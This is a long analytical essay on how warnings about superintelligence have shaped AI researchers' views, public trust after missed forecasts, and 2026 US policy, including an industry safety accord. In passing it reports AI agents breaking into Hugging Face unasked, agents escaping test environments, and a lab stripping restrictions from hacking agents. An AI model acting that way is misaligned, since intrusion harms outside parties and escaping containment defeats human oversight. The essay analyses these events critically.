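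Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, began to take the singularity seriously in 2006, partly because of rapid progress in his own field and partly because he had read books such as Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. He found it "sensational but on the whole extremely compelling". Kurzweil's flamboyant style embarrassed other researchers, but it did not put Davison off the argument. He still felt the stigma, and wrote that he risked "going out on a limb" among the serious scientists he hoped to be counted with.

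Russell said that senior researchers who had never expressed any concern in public were privately coming to think the issue very serious. More famous supporters might have made it easier for these researchers to speak publicly, without changing what they believed.

A list of ten worried experts can disprove the claim that no AI expert is worried, but it doesn't show whether most are. Alexander chose only researchers who agreed that something extraordinary was coming, and he was answering journalists who had kept quoting the same few sceptics. He acknowledged that competing lists of prominent figures could make the field look more divided than it was.

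### What researchers say in surveys

Surveys should give a better idea of the whole field. In a 2014 survey by Müller and Bostrom, which Scott Alexander cites on Slate Star Codex, AI researchers on average expected an even chance of human-level AI by 2040. The survey came a year before the open letter that followed the famous warnings Alexander was discussing, so researchers had probably not all ruled the subject out before celebrities took it up. Alexander conceded that people who found the idea absurd might have been less likely to answer.

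Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed a far larger group, 2,778 researchers, in 2023. The median answer to one question about human extinction was 5%. The results of the 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers that Alexander cited against Pinker seem gloomier, since over half saw at least a 10% chance, but that survey also counted outcomes as bad as extinction. The difference therefore does not show that opinion changed within a year.

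Asking for a probability also doesn't show what researchers think of the people who give the warnings. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer by asking 111 people with experience in AI whether they agreed with nine statements. The survey defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is closer to what most people mean by superintelligence. The table covers five of the statements. It gives the share of respondents who agreed with each one and each profession's average answer, from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

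| Statement | Agreed | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

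The second and last rows are the most useful for judging the effects of hype. Since 43% thought people overstated the risks and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have believed both, provided everyone answered both questions. They apparently found some of the warnings exaggerated without concluding that the subject was worthless. Supporters of restraint often assume that scientists who are irritated by exaggerated warnings will dismiss the whole subject. Cryobiologists largely did dismiss it, but many AI researchers seem not to have done so.

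Few people consider safety work a waste of time, which is also encouraging for the field. Surprisingly, the safety researchers agreed with this view slightly more than people in industry did. We shouldn't make much of the difference, because every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered.

Field also tested how much participants knew about the theory behind the warnings. Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as keeping themselves running. The paper's abstract gives the share who had heard of it as 21%, which doesn't fit with 37% knowing at least a little about it. A third of participants were just as unfamiliar with the "alignment problem",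 the difficulty of making AI do what people intend. The least concerned participants tended to be the least familiar with such ideas.

Field concluded that people who want to communicate the danger should begin by explaining the basic concepts. That may be good advice, but the correlation doesn't show that it would work. People who find a subject implausible rarely study its terms, and those who find it alarming may choose to work on it. Similarly, astrologers know far more astrological terms than astronomers do and are much less sceptical about astrology. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from an AI risk fellowship in Cambridge, where they would have learned the concepts whether or not the concepts had persuaded them.

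Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Researchers who thought the whole subject was science fiction could easily have deleted the message, so a survey like this is likely to miss the people who matter most to the argument that publicity drives scientists away.

How a warning reaches researchers may also matter. Field reports that in 2022 Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI experts about the danger. They preferred to read about it in work written for, and usually by, people in machine learning, with more technical detail and less philosophy. This fits Smalley's complaint that Drexler wouldn't talk about "real chemistry". It also suggests that a popular book need not put researchers off if there is a technical paper they can read next.

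None of these surveys asked why people had changed their minds, and they can't separate the effects of public talk, famous supporters and better machines, all of which became more prominent at about the same time. Selman and Davison both attribute much of the change to progress in AI. That makes sense, because researchers can check whether a machine recognises a face but learn little from a celebrity's opinion. But researchers still had to interpret that progress, and someone who had never heard of an intelligence explosion might have seen the same machines and thought only of better driverless cars.

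Researchers' tolerance may also depend on what the campaigners want. In 2015, Alexander found that articles about sceptical AI researchers repeated two points: that human-level AI was nowhere near and that anyone who demanded a ban on AI research was an idiot. He agreed with both "whole-heartedly" and said the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. By 2026 he wanted an international agreement to slow AI down, and Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to stop companies from building superintelligence at all. Few of Field's participants thought safety work was a waste of time, but they were judging other people's research and might feel differently about a law that stopped their own.

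## Whether predictions that miss their date discredit later warnings

AI researchers grew more worried as they watched machines improve, but people can also lose patience with a warning if its date passes and nothing happens. We can use probability theory to work out how much trust the forecaster should lose. The actual loss depends on what people heard her say and how they react to false alarms, which researchers have studied closely for weather warnings.

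### What a quiet deadline should cost

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2027 at 10%. You think she is equally likely to be reliable, in which case 10% is right, or an alarmist, in which case the true chance is only 1%. Then 2027 ends without a catastrophe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, compares how strongly each possibility led you to expect this. A quiet outcome had a 90% chance if she is reliable and a 99% chance if she is an alarmist. The probability that she is reliable is now

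(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.48.

Suppose you think a forecaster is 50% likely to be reliable, and she gives a 10% chance that an event will happen by a certain date. Assume the event has no chance of happening by then if she is unreliable. If the date passes without the event, the probability that she is reliable falls only slightly, to about 47%. If she had said 90% instead, it would fall to about 9%, and you should trust her very little.

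Small losses add up, though. If she gives the event a 10% chance of happening in each of ten years in a row and it never happens, the probability that she is reliable falls to about 28%.

She should also revise the forecast itself. If she gave the event a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2035, and 2027 passes without it, her forecast for 2035 should fall to about 44%, because 40 of the remaining 90 percentage points lie before 2035. She can reasonably keep worrying, but slightly less than before.

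One campaigner, who thinks AGI would carry a 90% chance of doom, expects people to say he cried wolf if humanity survives. He is willing to accept the damage to his reputation, and points out that one-in-ten outcomes aren't that uncommon. That is true, but his listeners would still be right to trust him much less.

### How a probability turns into a promise

Listeners can judge whether a missed date discredits a forecast only if they know how probable the forecaster thought it was. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies society and industry, described how that information gets lost. Careful thinkers call their scenario an illustration and list its assumptions. Activists, journalists and novelists then retell it without the caveats, sometimes because they understood only the story and often because they want a more sensational one.

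Some critics took the title of the scenario *AI 2027* to mean that its authors expected the apocalypse in 2027. The authors then added a note to say that 2027 was the single year they thought most likely for AGI, and that their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, ranged from 2028 to 2032. A forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably come later. The authors had explained this from the start, but only in a footnote.

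Newspapers also reported two different deadlines for Hubinger's estimate. Sceptics have accused Geoffrey Hinton of crying wolf, but his 2023 prediction that AI would become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years runs until 2043.

People can also mistake a precaution for a prediction. OpenAI delayed the release of its early language model GPT-2 while it studied misinformation and other misuse, and sceptics now cite the delay as a false alarm about catastrophe. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict requirements for a class of AI models that included some no larger than models already on the market. The threshold was probably too low, but proposing strict requirements for a model is different from predicting that it will cause a catastrophe.

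In each case, listeners may judge the forecaster by the second calculation when they should use the first. She can avoid this by refusing to give dates, as Yudkowsky does, but then nobody can show that she was wrong, which is also a reason to distrust her.

### False alarms about tornadoes

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, but the rate varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in places with higher and lower rates, allowing for other influences on casualties, such as a tornado's strength and how much warning people had. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more.

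These effects are large, but Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Places with many false alarms may also differ from other places in ways the data don't capture.

Surveys disagree about how people respond to false alarms. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people within a month of a tornado warning in their county. The county's actual false-alarm rate predicted whether people had taken protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. This is odd if false alarms affect behavior by making people distrust warnings, since people would presumably have to notice the false alarms first. Respondents also meant very different things by "false alarm", and some did not know what one was.

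Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 adults in the south-eastern United States and found no link between a county's false-alarm rate and protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves, perhaps because cautious people pay more attention to warnings. But the average participant lived in a county where about 87% of warnings had been false. With so few reliable counties for comparison, the surveys could easily have missed a real effect.

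People in individual towns can lose trust in warnings. After repeated false alarms from an emergency siren in Carnation, Washington, one resident told Nautilus, "I just don't trust it anymore," and said she would now wait to find out whether the danger was real.

### Icy roads and stated odds

Researchers can control false alarms in an experiment. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) had 388 students each run an imaginary road maintenance company through 60 forecasts of the overnight temperature. They could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the road froze, so salting made sense whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. Most received advice from a computer program, which LeClerc made more or less cautious for different groups. Some also saw the probability of freezing. The table shows how much the students trusted the forecasts, on a scale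 from 1 to 6.

| Chance of freezing at which the program advised salt | Advice that proved a false alarm | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.57 | 2.94 |

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports that students generally trusted a program less when its false alarms were more common. The differences were small, partly because even the most reliable program was wrong more than half the time. Raising the probability threshold for giving advice from 20% to 30% made no clear difference to students' trust, their decisions or how often they followed the advice. Telling them the probability improved their decisions and made them follow the advice more often. LeClerc and Joslyn concluded that this helped more than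 a slight reduction in false alarms. In an earlier version of the task, students who began with very inaccurate forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved.

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, compared warnings that gave the probability of a loss with warnings that only advised people what to do. In one version of their game, students could pay 75 tokens for safety or risk losing 100. A loss occurred half the time on average, so it was normally best to take the risk, but paying made sense in rounds where the chance of a loss was above 75%. In those rounds, students who saw the probability paid 88% of the time, while students who were only advised to pay did so 62% of the time. Both kinds of warning lost influence as false alarms built up, but advice without a probability lost more. Explaining how the advice was calculated did little to help.

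False alarms did not make students less willing to follow advice to carry on as normal. Bolton and Katok think people who stop trusting a forecast do what they would have done without it. If this applies to AI, where companies will continue by default, mistaken warnings may hurt people who want a slowdown more than mistaken reassurances hurt people who want companies to continue.

These experiments give some support for saying "10%" rather than "AI will kill us", but the warnings in Bolton and Katok's game concerned dangers with a chance above 75%, and most experts give far lower figures for extinction by AI. In LeClerc's first experiment, students who saw the odds tended not to apply salt when the chance of freezing was only just high enough to justify it. Giving an honest estimate of 10% may therefore protect a forecaster's reputation without getting anyone to act. Students who saw both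 the odds and a recommendation made fewer mistakes than students who saw neither, which suggests that a campaigner should give her probability and also say what action she thinks it justifies.

Tornado warnings also differ from AI warnings in that people in tornado country hear many of them, soon learn whether each one was right, and know that tornadoes exist. According to Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026), false alarms generally don't make people less likely to respond, as long as they understand the basis for the warning. Few people understand the basis for warnings about superintelligence. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends that agencies be open with the public to protect trust. AI forecasters could follow this advice by announcing their own misses before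 their critics do.

### From alarm to lull and back

Public attention to AI risk has risen, fallen and risen again. In 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an open letter demanding a pause in AI development, and leading scientists warned of extinction. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) introduced an interview with Nate Soares by saying that people had "moved on" and started using AI for work, for school and to plan their children's birthday parties.

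This is only an impression, but others had noticed something similar. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said at a conference that people were starting to discount the predictions because companies kept releasing AI systems that did not end the world. Neither account mentions a forecast whose date had passed. People seem to have become used to AI, which could have happened even if every forecaster had stated their uncertainty accurately.

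Attention to the warnings returned in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. About a third of Americans told pollsters that they saw a high risk of extinction, which suggests that the quiet years had not destroyed the warnings' credibility. The old warnings may still have done some damage, since the break-in might have frightened even more people if they had never heard a false alarm.

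The lull and the revival are also relevant to Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry that by 2028 the alarm of 2023 would look silly. Some readers had replied that AI would remain too impressive for people to dismiss the alarm. One thought that even if research stagnated, personal assistants, AI companions and automation would affect so many people that nobody would dismiss AI the way people had dismissed nanotechnology. Another disagreed, expecting that training would keep chatbots from going rogue and everything would seem fine to anyone who wasn't thinking deeply about the danger.

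Both were partly right by autumn 2026. AI had kept improving and had become part of ordinary life, but until that summer many people had treated it as a convenience and lost interest in the danger. Then some agents went rogue, but they didn't cause a catastrophe. Ó hÉigeartaigh's scenario covers more than another year, and he was describing a world in which dangerous AI is more than a decade away. If it is closer, we can't judge from 2026 whether he was right about how the public would react to a long wait.

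### The charge that the doomers are nearly always wrong

Some commentators had begun to ridicule the warnings before attention returned. Casey Mock, who writes the newsletter Tomorrow's Mess, said the doomers' forecasts had been "nearly without exception, wrong". Marcus quoted him approvingly in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* and feared "a boy-who-cried wolf situation" when true AGI arrives.

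Mock complained mainly about politics. He thought the doomers had expected people in power to respond sensibly to careful arguments, and had not considered what impulsive officials would do with a technology they had heard was "the hinge of history". Marcus gives the example of Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon. When Dario Amodei refused to let the government use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for drones that kill without human supervision, Hegseth signed a contract with OpenAI instead. Mock's complaint is a serious criticism of the campaigners' political judgement, but it doesn't show that they gave a date for a catastrophe and got it wrong.

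Specific predictions of AI catastrophe that have proved false are surprisingly hard to find. A writer who shares the fear of extinction asked for examples on Twitter and received none that met her standard. Her request reached fewer than 10,000 people, many of whom probably agreed with her, and she judged the answers herself. Still, the critics she was answering had not cited any either. She added that if AI capable of overpowering humanity does not appear within ten years, it will be fair to say that her side cried wolf.

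*AI 2027* does give dates, but none of its authors' median dates for AGI had arrived by the end of 2026. Critics can say that the authors have not yet been proved right, a much weaker charge than Mock's.

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are easier to grade. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from specialists and people with good forecasting records, has found that experts underestimated recent progress. Sceptics have made the same mistake. In a draft from summer 2025, Marcus wrote that he was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which language models truly acted without human intervention. A year later, OpenAI's agents coordinated a break-in that nobody had asked for. Marcus also thought it absurd to expect all the models' weaknesses to disappear within two or three years, and he may yet be right.

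So Mock's "nearly without exception" is too strong. But the forecasters who expected rapid progress have not shown that they are right about extinction, because machines can become far more capable without killing anyone. A correct prediction of good programming tools is a reason to trust a forecaster's technical judgement more, but a much weaker reason to raise one's estimate of the danger.

### A century of failed apocalypses

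Landau-Taylor places AI in a much longer series of predicted catastrophes. After the First World War, many people expected new weapons to destroy civilisation. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin said the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Later generations feared radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and a planet too hot to live on. Some of Landau-Taylor's judgements are contentious, especially his view that the theory of nuclear winter has largely failed its tests, but civilisation has survived so far.

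He thinks these fears spread because people want stories in which technology destroys its makers. Each began with a sound argument that something could destroy civilisation if it went far enough, but advocates then jumped to the conclusion that it would happen soon. Thelot goes further in *The AI Apocalypse*, calling the AI apocalypse "no different" from earlier prophecies and therefore of less concern to policymakers.

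A run of failed forecasts is a reason to doubt the next one, but a weaker reason than it seems. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that the next forecast will come true as one more than the number of past successes, divided by two more than the number of past forecasts. With seven failures and no successes, that is 1 in 9, or about 11%, and it would take about a hundred failures to bring it down to 1%. The rule is too generous here, because it assumes at the outset that such forecasts are as likely to be mostly right as mostly wrong. But even someone who started out much more sceptical could not conclude from seven failures alone that the risk is negligible.

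The record of human extinction predictions is also bound to look reassuring, because nobody would be left to check it if one had come true. This doesn't apply to forecasts of famine or flooded cities, since many people would have survived to confirm those.

People may have prevented some predicted disasters by acting on the warnings. By Landau-Taylor's own account, wealthy countries required factories to clean up their waste in the 1970s and replaced the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. Programmers spent more than a decade repairing software that would have misread the year 2000. When few computers failed, many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary. A warning that works can look exactly like a false alarm, so the people who gave it may lose credibility even though they were right.

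A warning's credibility also depends on who gives it. In 2008 a man with a minor in physics sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he feared it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists overwhelmingly agreed that the collider was safe. AI researchers do not agree to that extent about whether superintelligence would be safe.

Landau-Taylor accepts that technology has become more destructive since 1918 and wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits. He does not claim that the earlier failures refute the case against AI. His history counts mainly against predictions that catastrophe will come soon. It also suggests that failed predictions of apocalypse lose credibility slowly. He estimates that people give such a prediction 20 or 30 years before most of them drift away, usually without anyone having refuted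 it. If AI follows this pattern, warnings would lose much less credibility if no catastrophe had happened by 2028 than if none had happened by 2050.

People do not always turn against a forecaster who was wrong. European civilisation survived the war Baldwin feared, which killed about 7% of Europe's population. Many thinkers still felt that the war had vindicated the pessimists, and became more certain that humanity would destroy itself. Something similar may have happened after the break-in at Hugging Face, which was nothing like extinction but made older warnings of extinction seem more plausible.

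## What talk of superintelligence has done to policy and industry

Executives, investors and officials hear the same warnings as the public, but they have the power to act on them and may not react as voters would. Someone who hears that a machine could overpower humanity may want to ban it, invest in it, or make sure their own country gets it first. Critics can therefore say that talk of superintelligence has enriched AI companies, while campaigners say it has moved governments to act, and both may be partly right.

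### Free publicity

In his essay on the doomers' own goal, Marcus argues that people who wanted to slow AI down have sped it up. Their claims that language models would soon change the world gave the companies free publicity, which helped them grow. The claims also helped persuade the White House that the models were critical to the nation's survival, so officials came to want them and began using them in war while they were still unreliable. He thinks the campaign's biggest effect has been to make the companies far more powerful than they deserve to be.

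Marcus wants much more work on safety and thinks that even 10 or 20 years would not be a long time to prepare for AGI. He criticizes people who said AGI was about to arrive, so most of his criticism would not apply to a campaigner who discussed superintelligence without giving an early date.

His main example of a government that covets AI is Pete Hegseth's quarrel with Anthropic, but he says hype explains the quarrel only "perhaps in part". Hegseth wanted AI for surveillance and drones, which could appeal to a defence chief who had never heard of superintelligence. AI companies also have ordinary customers. Singal notes in *Will AI Kill You?* that a large and growing share of programmers now supervise AI agents that write the code. Their employers have a reason to pay for these agents whether or not they believe AI could end the world.

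How the companies began is better evidence. In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, used the Singularity Summit to reach the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of their first backers. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed teasing a fierce critic, and Yudkowsky says he told Altman that founding OpenAI seemed foolish. But both accounts can be true, because an entrepreneur can learn from Yudkowsky that superintelligence is possible and enormously important, then ignore his advice not to build it.

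People at Anthropic seem to have been driven by fear as well as ambition. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. His company tried to find a middle way. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, Jacob Coxon described the same reasoning less kindly, saying that people at Anthropic understand the danger well but feel compelled to race because they believe someone less careful will otherwise get there first. If so, sincere warnings gave conscientious engineers a reason to join the race, which mere publicity could not have done.

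Nobody can say how much later today's AI would have arrived without any of this. Google had its own money and researchers, and neural networks would have improved with more data and computing power regardless of what Yudkowsky wrote. The talk had not lost credibility with these founders, who believed what they heard about the power of superintelligence but were less persuaded that nobody should build it.

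### A fairy tale that still does harm

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the founders are chasing something that may not be possible. Just after Coxon resigned, he argued in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that OpenAI and Anthropic can't create superintelligence because nobody knows how, and larger language models won't be nearly enough. He thinks the companies avoid this difficulty by claiming that AI will work out the missing steps for itself, an argument I. J. Good made in the 1960s.

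Newport still considers the belief dangerous, because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do. He blames that attitude for the attack on Hugging Face. In his account, OpenAI wanted a good result on a hacking test that it saw as a step towards superintelligence, so it took a common kind of software agent, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran many of them in a poorly contained test. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping that at least one will finish the course without crashing.

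He acknowledges that money may also have been a motive, since OpenAI hoped to sell shares to the public and a good score might have impressed investors. He gives more weight to ideology because of what people connected to the companies have told him, which readers can't check. One reader replied that companies have to test such agents because rivals and criminals will use them anyway, and that AI systems from Meta and a Chinese company had also escaped their test environments. If the reader is right, odd beliefs at OpenAI and Anthropic can't be the whole explanation.

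Newport had already mocked the subject in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, which appeared soon after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He asked readers to imagine someone lecturing a bioethics conference on fences for a cloned tyrannosaur without explaining why anybody would soon be able to clone one. He thought that people like Yudkowsky had spent years asking what would happen *if* superintelligence arrived, and that the excitement over ChatGPT had led them to ask what would happen *when* it did. Nordmann had complained of the same shift from "if" to "when" in 2007.

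A safety researcher who also doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence used Newport's comparison against him. The researcher argued that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a tyrannosaur, and the sceptics among them thought it would take 15 years instead of five, people at the conference would want to hear about fences. Newport's comparison works only if superintelligence is very far off, and he underestimated what AI could do. He wrote in the same essay that the best coding models struggled to produce anything more advanced than basic demonstrations. Within a year, OpenAI's agents had organised a break-in by themselves, though they may still be a long way from superintelligence.

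Newport called Anthropic's worried employees "far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably", and gave this as his reason for wanting outsiders to intervene. Hurford had warned that people who seem weird lose influence. Newport did distrust the employees giving the warnings, but their weirdness made him more willing to support restrictions on their employers.

Dave Karpf, who often dissects technology executives' manifestos, reacted similarly to Amodei's essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race, preparing to sell shares, and boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. He wanted people to take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power.

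Singal objects to judging people's claims by how odd they seem. Newport, in a column for *The New York Times*, contrasted the rationalists with calmer figures such as Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Singal replied that Huang has more reason than anyone to oppose alarm, since AI companies buy his chips.

### Fantasy or ruse

Governments listened respectfully to the warnings in November 2023, when Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. When France hosted a later summit in the series in February 2025, the title no longer included the word "safety". J. D. Vance, the American vice president, told delegates in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He added that when a large, established company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

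Donald Trump went further in September 2026, telling reporters that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Schwartz, *Trump says AI doesn’t need more guardrails despite industry warnings*). The next day, he dismissed warnings that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*. He said the only guardrails AI needed were those provided by a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

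These remarks seem to confirm that talk of extinction makes regulation easier to ridicule, but Trump had other objections too. He thought that restrictions would help China, that AI and data centres could do more for the economy than oil or gold, and that the government already had enough power over AI companies. Someone with these objections would probably also oppose costly rules about privacy or bias, so we can't conclude that milder warnings would have won him over. Critics of SB 1047 in Washington had also talked about China and competition. Senator Ted Cruz has accepted that AI needs some "rules and guardrails" but called attempts to slow it down an "impossible endeavor".

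Vance also suspects that companies want safety rules for their own benefit. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to write rules that serve it. Safety rules can favour large companies without anyone mentioning competitors. If a licence to build advanced AI cost $50 million a year in tests and paperwork, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on the licence, while a start-up with annual revenue of $100 million would spend 50%.

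Amodei exposed himself to criticism by asking for government help so that the leading companies could coordinate. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on how much to produce, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly might break that rule. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes Aidan Gomez, head of the smaller Canadian company Cohere, who called the proposal "a cartel by any other name". David Sacks, an investor who had advised Trump on AI, told the companies to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic. He said that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it, and that demanding their preferred regulations first would look like blackmail. Huang had already accused the AI companies of stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products.

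The companies' willingness to act before the government does weakens Sacks's point. Amodei immediately promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Altman promised the same and said that companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. These promises burden the leading companies rather than start-ups, the opposite of what one would expect from regulatory capture.

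But letting inspectors in doesn't slow anything down, and Amodei wanted other companies to join in any slowdown. A company that slowed down alone might lose customers to rivals that didn't. Both a sincere executive and one hoping to form a cartel would therefore want a joint agreement, so Amodei's request for one does little to show which he is.

In 2018 a researcher who studies catastrophic risks warned that doubt about superintelligence could become a political tool. From the 1950s, tobacco companies had answered evidence that smoking causes cancer by insisting that the science was unsettled. They only had to persuade officials and the public, not scientists, that it was too early to regulate. The same strategy could work for AI, because some of the world's richest companies have profits to protect and can quote many honest sceptics. The doubt could also last a long time, since nobody can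 test a superintelligence before someone builds one.

The researcher described a second motive, related more to reputation than profit. AI scientists remembered that failed grand predictions had led to funding cuts, and might play down superintelligence to protect their field. The AAAI panel's plan to reassure the public could have served this purpose, though nothing shows that the panel's members were insincere.

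In 2018 there were only hints of either kind of politics. By 2026 President Trump was calling the danger a hoax while praising the industry's economic value, which looks more like the tobacco companies' strategy. One large difference is that some of the AI industry's own leaders were giving the warnings. A sceptic's motive does not make him wrong, and it is often more useful to ask what he wants done. Newport doubts superintelligence at least as firmly as Trump does, but he wants the companies restrained, so he can hardly be using doubt to protect them.

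### From a resignation to an accord

Coxon had an unusually good answer to anyone who called his warning a marketing stunt, because he left Anthropic with no shares and had nothing to gain from a higher share price. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity to leave Anthropic* reports that he left after four months, and employees have to stay for six before they own any of their shares. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried that it might do so as the race intensified, so his accusation that the companies were gambling with people's lives was largely a forecast of how they would behave.

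He added that many executives and senior researchers choose words that will sound sensible in the press but admit in private that they are afraid. Critch and Krueger worried about this kind of concealment, though this is only one man's account of it.

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts on 8 September reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger supported him, and on 9 September Geoffrey Hinton defended Hubinger's estimate on television. The same day, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He stressed that the people building the technology had admitted it could threaten humanity's future. Sanders had already called for regulation, so the warning strengthened his argument but did not change his position.

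On 12 September Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed starting with embedded evaluators, then having companies in democratic countries coordinate, and finally trying to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis supported him. Sanders thought this was a start, but still wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence. Trump rejected further regulation two days later.

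Yet on 29 September the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. According to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, the companies committed to set up strong internal controls to track what their AI can do, create teams to run those controls, work with independent auditors, and appoint an independent committee to oversee the teams.

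Trump called the accord morally binding, but according to iDNES.cz, he doesn't share the campaigners' fear of losing control of AI and thinks nobody can slow it down. The accord let him respond to public alarm without agreeing with it or asking Congress for a law.

Three weeks after Coxon's warning, six companies had agreed with the president to regulate themselves. This agreement supports one part of the distraction argument, the fear of self-regulation, better than anything Swoboda and colleagues found in 2025. Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy quoted in Prospect, fears that if governments write rules for "a future fantasy" they will lose sight of who has power now. But this administration already preferred cooperation to regulation, so it might well have chosen a voluntary accord whatever the warnings were about.

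The administration kept to this approach for the rest of the year. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026) says the force would consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. On 3 December its members met the six companies to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form a safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. They were also to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January, and aimed for their board committees to have met by then.

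An auditor hired by a company may be less independent than the evaluators Amodei proposed, because the company can usually replace one who causes trouble. None of the commitments the White House listed in December limits how fast companies may improve their AI.

### A word that lost its meaning

By the end of 2026 the American government was using the word "superintelligence" more freely than most campaigners ever had, but Trump used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that he said he was banning the term "artificial intelligence" after becoming angry that *The Wall Street Journal* had not adopted his replacement. Most publications ignored the ban.

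In November the Department of Justice announced the Super Intelligence Task Force mentioned in Engadget's headline. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its main concerns as misuse by foreign governments, criminal organisations and fraudsters. The task force is also meant to advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The department's use of "super intelligence" therefore covers even a chatbot that helps a swindler write emails.

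Counting uses of "superintelligence" in government documents would suggest an enormous shift in the Overton window in 2026, but much of it would be a change of name. The new usage may make the word sound less like science fiction. It may also make the original idea harder to explain, because campaigners who ask officials to prevent superintelligence will first have to say that they don't mean the AI officials already have.

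### Words and incidents

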